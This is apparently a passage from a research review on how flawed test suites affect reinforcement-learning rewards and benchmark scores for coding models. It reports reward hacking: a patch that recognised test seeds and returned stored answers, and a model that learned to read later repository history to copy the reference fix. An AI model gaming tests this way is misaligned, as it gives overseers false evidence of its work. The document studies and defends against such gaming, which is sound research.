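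However, a passing patch may simply be correct. For the revised audit of November 2026, Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. The second step follows a method from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the reference fix. Excluding those leaves 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. In one of the 11, a patch for the web framework Django was supposed to convert binary data to bytes but returned the word "memoryview" whatever the data contained.

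If the 49 tasks were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from 13% to 36%. But they come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the real uncertainty is larger. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may be a valid alternative, so Rajan reports a stricter count that includes only patches that differ from it on an input the issue describes. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

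| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Tasks where it differs on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so these rates depend on the attacker as well as on the tests.

Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, which was built for training, unlike SWE-bench Verified, which is meant for evaluation. Of the 16 tasks with usable results, four (25%) had a passing patch. On two of those four, the patches appear to match the reference, so between two and four tasks had a passing patch that differed from it. Because the sample is so small, the 95% intervals for two and four tasks together span about 3% to 50%.

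*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,515 R2E-Gym tasks with an agent running Qwen3.8-27B. The agent received the issue, the tests and the reference patch for each task, then wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them through the scorer used in training. It judged the tests too loose on 986 of these tasks (28%), and on 5,351 of 17,861 tasks (30%) across R2E-Gym and two other collections. When the same model later tried to strengthen the tests it had judged too loose, it found no weakness in about 5% of them.

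### Wrong patches in training data

An attacker's patches show what the tests allow, but a model trying to fix the issue may seldom write patches like them. Rajan therefore also checked patches that had passed their tests, taken from three public sets of training data. A language model reviewed the patches that differed from the reference on a case the issue describes.

| Training data | Passing patches checked | Judged wrong |
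|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

A few of the wrong patches were blatant hacks. One recognised the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a stored table.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a much higher share of wrong patches in another training collection, SWE-Gym. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches written by Qwen3.5-9B before training, 26.1% were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. Rajan's reviews covered only behaviour the issue describes, so the two studies count largely different faults. Both figures are shares of accepted patches, not false-positive rates.

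### What benchmark scores can show

If weak tests inflate scores, models should do better on the tasks that have them. Rajan checked this using 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, comparing tasks that people had rated as equally difficult. In the June version, models scored 14.1 points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on the others.

All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so their agreement doesn't show that the gap would hold for other tasks. To test this, Rajan drew random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings, and 8% of them had a gap at least as large. Removing the three tasks flagged by mistake reduced the gap to 7.6 points, which 25% of random sets matched.

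The 28 tasks on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in its first run show a gap of 28.6 points, and almost no random set of tasks has a gap that large. But these tasks may be easier in ways the difficulty rating doesn't capture. A small, simple fix is easier for an honest model to write, and its tests may also be easier for an attacker to pass. Rajan drew random sets that also matched on whether the attacker could pass the task at all, and 9% of these had a gap at least that large. With three attacker runs pooled, 1.4% did. Weak tests probably raise scores somewhat, but most of the gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass.

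A score gap also doesn't identify which patches were wrong. Identifying them requires testing the patches, as *SWE-ABS* (2026) did with strengthened tests for SWE-bench Verified. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before (19.8%). This figure overstates how many patches were wrong if the new tests also reject correct ones.

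### Tests that reject correct patches

New tests often reject correct patches. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches from the audit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. One asserted that a Django function decodes HTML characters, but the function is meant to encode them. If these tests had been used as rewards, they would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

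Running each new test on the reference patch catches tests that reject correct code, but not tests that fail to reject wrong patches. Among the tests that passed this check, a language model judge classified 42 as blocking the wrong patch they targeted, but 16 of these let it through. In a run without the check, the judge rated 7 of 8 weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan's later pipeline also runs each test on the wrong patch. It produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

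A test that passes on the reference patch may still fail on a different correct patch. SWE-ABS found new tests that depended on details of the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests before its main evaluation.

The projects' own tests can also reject correct patches. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examine each condition that SWE-Gym's tests check. When either model flagged a condition as possibly rejecting a correct patch, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. By this method, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. For example, one issue requests a warning in the data library pandas without specifying the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence the developers wrote.

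In the sample used for training, this fault affected 74% of the tasks that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task that looks too hard may therefore just have a faulty test. The difference also appears when using labels that human annotators made for an earlier study (61% compared with 21%).

Liu and colleagues classed only 17.6% of their 17,861 tasks as too restrictive. However, they gave each task a single verdict and put the tasks they could fix by adding a missing requirement to the issue in a separate category. They also studied different collections of tasks.

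### Training with original and strengthened tests

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on 4,889 tasks whose tests they had judged too loose, once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. An agent had tightened existing tests or added new ones, about four per task on average. Each new suite had to accept the reference patch and reject the original code, and the agent's instructions ruled out tests that depend on private details of the reference. Liu and colleagues evaluated both runs on 483 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with four attempts at each.

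The model trained with strengthened tests was ahead at every checkpoint Liu and colleagues compared. It reached 59.1% after 200 updates, while the other run never exceeded 55.5% in its first 350 updates. The untrained model scored 47.4%. The lead of at least 3.6 points at update 200 is larger than most of the gains on contest problems, but there was only one run per test suite. In their other experiments, differences below about 2 points were within the normal variation between runs.

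Part of the lead may come from the rule for choosing training tasks, which permanently retired a task once all eight rollouts passed. After 250 updates, the run with the original tests had retired 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% in the run with the strengthened tests. Loose tests can cause a task to be retired before the model has really solved it. In a separate run, the same 4B model also got worse at retired tasks, with its average reward on them falling from about 0.95 to 0.85 over 150 updates. Stricter tests may therefore have helped partly by keeping tasks in training longer, and that benefit might be smaller in a setup that never retires tasks.

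### Removing false negatives and false positives separately

Zhang, Xu and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of the two errors. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, using GRPO without division by the standard deviation, groups of 8 and three seeds per set:

- The original set kept its issues and tests unchanged.
- The filtered set replaced the tasks that the untrained model never solved with tasks it sometimes solved.
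- The audited set excluded tasks with a test known to reject correct patches, apart from 42 that the team had repaired by clarifying the issue. It matched the original set in difficulty.
- The hardened set was the audited set with 493 extra tests, spread over 143 tasks, to catch false positives.

They evaluated the models on 397 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on SWE-bench Pro, which includes other programming languages. The table gives pass@1 in percent and the average gain over the untrained model in percentage points.

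| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Filtered | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Hardened | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

Models trained on the audited set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original set. Averaged over both benchmarks, each of the three audited runs gained more than any of the three original runs, which would happen by chance 1 time in 20. The two sets share 314 tasks, but the audited set has new tasks in place of the faulty ones, so some of the improvement could come from the new tasks rather than from removing the faulty ones.

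Filtering out unsolved tasks did not help. Nearly all groups from the faulty tasks among them had uniform rewards, so those tasks had almost no effect on training. Faulty tasks that the model never solved made up 11% of all groups in the original runs but under 1% of the groups with mixed rewards. The filter kept the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which supplied about 20% of the mixed groups. In one group for the pandas task, all eight patches added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed. Four others failed only because of the wording, so the update favoured guessing the sentence over fixing the issue.

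Hardening the tests made no detectable difference to scores on SWE-bench Verified. Models trained on the hardened set scored 0.1 points lower than those trained on the audited set, with a 95% interval of roughly ±2.4 points based on the spread between seeds. This result cannot rule out a gain of one or two points, as in the contest experiments.

Training with the extra tests also made the policy only 0.4 to 1.8 points more likely to pass them. On the 143 hardened tasks, training reward was about 13 points lower than with the audited set. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues used the extra tests to re-grade patches from the audited runs, which had trained without them, the reward fell by nearly as much.

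This doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' result. They strengthened the tests on every task, while the hardened set changed the reward for only about one in twenty passing patches. The hardened set's extra tests caught only a quarter of the false positives, and training lasted only 80 updates, while Liu and colleagues' model reached 59.1% after 200. Both teams also graded the trained models with the benchmarks' own tests, which accept some wrong patches and could hide an improvement.

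Stricter tests cannot stop an agent from copying the real fix, because a copied fix is correct and passes any valid test. Many repository tasks include the project's full version history, which contains the reference patch. When Liu and colleagues trained a 9B model without removing that history, the share of rollouts in which the model ran a command to view later versions rose from about 5% at update 10 to 99% by update 200. The team now deletes the later history before training starts.

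## Which measure of test quality predicts the training benefit

Comparing test suites by training on each one takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues used 32 H200 graphics processors for the runs that compared RobustTests with its alternatives. An adequacy metric could save most of that compute if it ranks suites in the same order as training does.

| Measure | What it measures | What it costs | Compared with training results? |
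|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | size of the suite | nothing | yes, for six suites |
| Code coverage | share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run | one monitored run per test and program | apparently not |
| Mutation score | share of deliberately altered programs that fail at least one test | one run per test and altered program | apparently not |
| TPR and TNR | share of right programs accepted and of wrong ones rejected | a pool of programs known to be right or wrong | yes, for six suites |
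| Precision and J | combinations of TPR and TNR | the same pool, plus the policy's accuracy for precision | only by calculation from the same six suites |
| Test case Space Polarization (TSP) | variety of the faults that the tests expose | one run per test and faulty program | yes, for about seven suites |

### Number of tests, code coverage and mutation score

The number of tests predicts the training benefit reasonably well when the same method produced all the suites, but poorly across methods. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, accuracy after training rose with each larger version of CodeContests+, but CodeContests-O gave the best result with only 40 tests per problem. Zhang and colleagues compared suites that all had about 40 tests per problem, and models trained on them with the same plain reward differed by up to 2.6 points on LiveCodeBench.

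Code coverage is awkward here because it describes one program at a time. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the HardTests paper, points out that reinforcement learning tests hundreds of programs per problem, which makes coverage-based methods less practical. Coverage also misses slow algorithms. If a program walks each path to the root of a tree, a test with one small tree can execute every line, but the program times out only on a large, deep tree. Papers on training sometimes use the word "coverage" more loosely. Wang and colleagues, for example, check the "coverage" of their tests by measuring true positive and true negative rates.

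A mutation score is in effect a TNR for artificial mistakes. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤, and counts how many of the altered programs (mutants) fail the suite. No one has to label the mutants, but running 40 tests on each of 100 mutants takes 4,000 runs per problem. *MIST-RL* (2026) reduces this number by running each new test only on mutants that earlier tests have not caught.

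*MIST-RL* and *Ockhamareto* (2026) both use mutants to train a model that writes tests. *Ockhamareto* scores a suite as 0.8 times its mutation score plus 0.2 times the share of its tests that the reference solution passes. It leaves out coverage, which it describes as closely correlated with mutation score but weaker and easy to game. For example, a test that checks only that a function returns something can add coverage without checking whether the answer is right.

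Neither method shows whether suites with higher mutation scores train better code models. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) compares both measures with the detection of real bugs, not with training results. Mutants also may not resemble a policy's mistakes, because many of the wrong programs that language models write are too slow, and a small change to an efficient program rarely produces a slow algorithm.

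### Precision and J across six suites

Cai and colleagues trained the same model with each of six test suites and measured each suite's TPR and TNR, which makes their study the best available test of these measures. The table adds J and precision, calculated from those rates. The precision figures are for a policy that is right a quarter of the time, which is close to the starting model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

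| Suite | J | Precision | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+, small | 0.72 | 67% | 26.5% |
| HardTests | 0.57 | 68% | 26.5% |
| CodeContests | 0.67 | 61% | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+, medium | 0.74 | 72% | 29.2% |
| CodeContests+, large | 0.73 | 72% | 29.6% |
| CodeContests-O | 0.80 | 77% | 34.6% |

The ranking of the suites by J partly matches the training results. CodeContests-O ranks first on both, and the three suites with the lowest J produced the three lowest-scoring models. But the gaps in J don't match the gaps in score. HardTests has a J 0.14 lower than the small version of CodeContests+, yet the models trained with these two suites performed equally well. The large version of CodeContests+ has a J only 0.01 higher than the small one, yet its model scored 3 points higher.

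Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Its values for these suites are:

| Measure | All six suites | Without CodeContests-O |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| J | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| TNR | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Number of tests | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| TPR | 0.20 | −0.40 |

(Cai and colleagues give no number of tests for HardTests, so the calculation uses the dataset's overall average of 39.)

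Precision has the strongest correlation with the training benefit when all six suites are included, but this is not enough to show that it is the best measure. With six suites, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. If CodeContests-O is removed, the number of tests becomes the best predictor. Every correlation also depends on the order of the bottom three suites, whose scores differ by only 0.6 points and each come from a single training run.

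False negatives may still be harmful despite the low correlation for TPR. Five of the six suites have a TPR between 84% and 89%, which is too narrow a range to show much about the effect of larger differences. The sixth, HardTests, has a low TPR, which would explain its poor result. Precision and J both take TPR into account, which is why they fit slightly better than TNR alone.

Gupta and Joshi list the choice between precision and J as an open disagreement. The mean-field theory suggests that neither should always be the better predictor, because which suite is better can change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence from domains other than code that accuracy measured before training is only a rough guide to the training benefit. Language model judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But an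 answer checker that was far more accurate than a standard one raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

### How the rates depend on the programs judged

TPR, TNR and precision describe a suite together with a particular collection of programs. On the hardest problems in He and colleagues' evaluation, the precision of TACO's tests depended heavily on who had written the programs:

| Source of the programs | Precision | Wrong programs accepted per 100 right ones written |
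|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18% | 415 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 34% | 164 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 43 |
| People | 62% | 45 |

Much of this difference arises because the 7B model rarely solves these problems, so its wrong programs greatly outnumber its right ones. But TPR, which does not depend on how many programs are right, also varied. On the hardest problems, the CodeContests tests accepted all of the 7B model's correct programs, 92% of GPT-4o's and 80% of those written by people. The exact differences are uncertain because the 7B figure is based on few correct programs and the human programs came from a different set of problems. The trend may arise because a weak model solves only the simplest of the hard problems, whose tests are less likely to be faulty.

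The choice of programs used to measure two suites can reverse their ranking. HardTests was more precise than TACO on model-written programs but less precise on human ones. *CodeHacker* also used existing contest submissions, and its rates work out to an average J of 0.74 for TACO and 0.70 for HardTests. The model trained with HardTests did better in He and colleagues' training experiment, so only the rates measured on model-written programs predicted the right order. This is only one comparison, the gap in pass@1 was small, and *CodeHacker* removed invalid tests and repaired checkers before measuring.

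Published TPRs for CodeContests also disagree. Cai and colleagues report 85%. *CodeHacker* reports 99% for problems with a single valid output and 85% for problems that need a checker. Wang and colleagues counted the suites that rejected nearly every correct program, and their count implies an average TPR of at most 65%.

Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement:

- *CodeHacker* removed invalid inputs first. About 29% of the CodeContests tests failed its validator.
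- Cai and colleagues discarded any supposedly correct solution that failed a public test, which tends to raise the TPR.
- Wang and colleagues tested the original suites, which had no checkers. Cai and colleagues found that adding checkers raised the TPR of every dataset they tried and slightly lowered the TNR.

These choices can change which suite looks better. HardTests has a J well below that of CodeContests when calculated from Cai and colleagues' rates (0.57 against 0.67), but slightly above it when calculated from *CodeHacker*'s (0.70 against 0.69). A team that wants to predict its own training results should therefore measure error rates with the same checkers, time limits and test harness it will use for the reward.

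### Variety of faults and the TSP metric

Zhang and colleagues offer the only direct proposal for a metric that predicts training results. They call it Test case Space Polarization (TSP) and base it on a measure of how fragmented a landscape is. The formula is

TSP = (1/M) · Σ [ −(n_s/N) · log₂(n_s/N) ]

where M is the number of faulty programs and N the number of tests in the suite. The sum is an entropy, which is high when tests are spread evenly over many categories.

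The paper defines n_s as the number of times a specific test s appears in the suite. Taken literally, this definition makes the metric useless, because every n_s is 1 in a suite without duplicates, and TSP then equals log₂(N)/M whatever the tests do. The formula makes sense if s stands for a failure pattern, meaning the set of faulty programs that fail a given test. This reading also fits how the team selects tests for RobustTests, since they cluster tests by failure pattern.

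Suppose there are four faulty programs, A, B, C and D, and each suite has eight tests:

| Suite | Programs that fail its tests | Entropy in bits | TSP | Faulty programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | A on six tests, A and B on two | 0.81 | 0.20 | 2 of 4 |
| Varied | A, B, C and D on two tests each | 2 | 0.50 | 4 of 4 |
| Varied with a gap | A, B, C, and A with B, on two tests each | 2 | 0.50 | 3 of 4 |
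| Uniform | all four programs on all eight tests | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 |

TSP correctly ranks the varied suite above the repetitive one. But it gives the suite that misses program D the same score as the varied suite, and it gives the uniform suite the lowest possible score even though that suite rejects every faulty program. If the reward requires passing every test, the uniform suite would give all four programs the correct reward. However, these programs represent only some of the possible mistakes, and a suite with varied failure patterns may be more likely to catch others. A team could report TSP together with TNR to account for both the variety of failure patterns and the share of known faulty programs rejected.

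Dividing by M also makes TSP depend on the number of faulty programs. With 40 tests, the entropy cannot exceed log₂(40), or about 5.3 bits, so the highest possible TSP is 0.44 with 12 faulty programs and 0.22 with 24. Scores are therefore comparable only if every suite is run on the same faulty programs, and an average over problems gives more weight to problems with few faulty programs.

TSP also excludes correct programs, so it cannot detect false negatives. An invalid test can even raise the score if it fails an unusual combination of faulty programs. Zhang and colleagues attribute odd pass rates on some problems at high TSP to invalid tests that reject correct solutions.

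Zhang and colleagues plot TSP against LiveCodeBench score twice, once for the suites in their main comparison and once for versions of RobustTests with parts of the method left out. In both plots, higher TSP goes with higher scores, and RobustTests has the highest TSP and the highest score. Its TSP is about 7% above that of CodeContests+. They conclude that TSP can be used to estimate a dataset's potential before training, with little computation.

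The plots are weak evidence for that conclusion. All the points come from one model, Qwen3-32B, with no reported repeat runs. The four other suites scored within a point of each other, so the only sizeable gap in the main comparison is between RobustTests and the rest. The version of RobustTests with neither new tests nor clustering has the same score as CodeContests+ and is probably the same run, which would leave about seven separate suites across both plots.

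The TSP comparison also favored RobustTests. TSP measures the variety of failure patterns on the same faulty programs that the team used to write and select its tests, so the method raises TSP almost by design. A fairer comparison would use faulty programs that weren't used to build any of the suites.

Only RobustTests used partial credit in the main comparison, which is another confounder, but probably a minor one. Partial credit added about half a point, and the plot comparing versions of RobustTests used the same reward throughout. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, only 97 training problems were solved under one of the two rewards but not the other.

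Strictness is a more serious confounder. As TSP rose, fewer of Qwen3-32B's programs passed, so the more varied suites were probably also stricter. Without TNR figures, we cannot tell whether variety predicts anything that TNR would not. The best evidence for variety is the gain from clustering alone, but the more varied tests may have helped only because they caught more wrong programs.

*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) applies a similar idea during training. It trains one model to write both programs and tests, removes tests that behave alike, and rewards only tests that help separate right programs from wrong ones. Because the tests change as the model learns, the paper does not show whether the variety of a fixed suite predicts its training benefit.

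### Measuring errors on the policy's own programs

GRPO rewards only programs that the policy writes, so a suite's errors on other programs affect training only if the policy makes similar mistakes. This is the main reason to expect a suite's error rates on the policy's own programs to predict the training benefit better than its error rates on other programs. Rates measured on the policy's programs would also show whether the suite catches the slow programs that a weak model writes often and a strong one writes less often.

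Zhang's audit of MBPP comes closest to testing which measure of test quality predicts the training benefit. For each exercise, Zhang looked at the 16 samples from the untrained model and calculated the share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang then compared this with the same share among the programs rewarded during training.

The audit closely agreed with the measured leak. For one model, the rank correlation across 216 exercises was 0.80, and it barely changed after controlling for difficulty. It rose to 0.92 among the 73 exercises with a measured leak. For the other two models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. The audit is useful for deciding which tests to repair, since repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. Some of those repairs would have to be made to the extra tests.

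Sixteen samples per exercise can still miss a leak. Programs written during training exposed leaks in 74 exercises that the audit had classed as clean. In those exercises, typically 14 of the audit's samples had been accepted and none of them failed the extra tests, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 23%.

The audit predicted where wrong programs would earn reward, but it did not predict that this would make little difference to final accuracy. Zhang compared only two suites, so the study could not test whether the suite with better error rates on the policy's programs generally trains the better model.

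Error rates measured at the start of training can also go out of date, because the policy may learn to exploit systematic false positives or to avoid whatever triggers false negatives. Comparing the rates at the start and end of training would reveal either change. A short pilot run or the final version of an earlier model could provide an advance estimate of the final rates.

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report either FPR and FNR or J with an interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They note that no study has directly measured how far audits on fixed outputs understate exploitable errors during training. They describe the idea that error rates change with the policy as a hypothesis for checkers with reference answers. Zhang's MBPP runs give this hypothesis little support, because the rewarded errors did not spread. No published study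 appears to have tested whether error rates measured at the start of training, the end or both predict final accuracy across several suites.

### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would train one model on the same problems with many suites whose FPR and FNR vary separately. AtCoder problems would suit this, because their official tests have been publicly available and He and colleagues have already used them to judge programs. Researchers could keep the official tests hidden during training as a strict final check, and build the reward suites from other tests.

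Removing valid tests from a suite would raise its FPR without changing its FNR. Raising the FNR alone is harder, because the invalid tests added to do so would reject wrong programs as well as right ones. Researchers would also have to remove some valid tests to keep the FPR constant. Unlike random flips, these changes would produce systematic errors like those of real suites. Researchers could also build pairs of suites with equal FPR and FNR but different TSP to test whether variety has any value of its own.

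Combining each of three FPR levels with each of three FNR levels would give nine suites, or 27 runs with three seeds per suite. If runs vary as much as Plesner and colleagues' equivalent runs did, the design would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference between two levels of either error rate. The design should include suites that precision and J rank differently, such as one with an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 20% and another with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 5%.

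Before training, the team would record every candidate metric, including error rates on the untrained policy's programs and on human submissions. The hidden judge would then grade samples from the policy throughout training and score the final models on new problems. With nine suites, a rank correlation of about 0.7 would be statistically significant, but several metrics might reach it. To choose between them, the team would need a second set of suites and would have to fix the predicted order of those suites before training.
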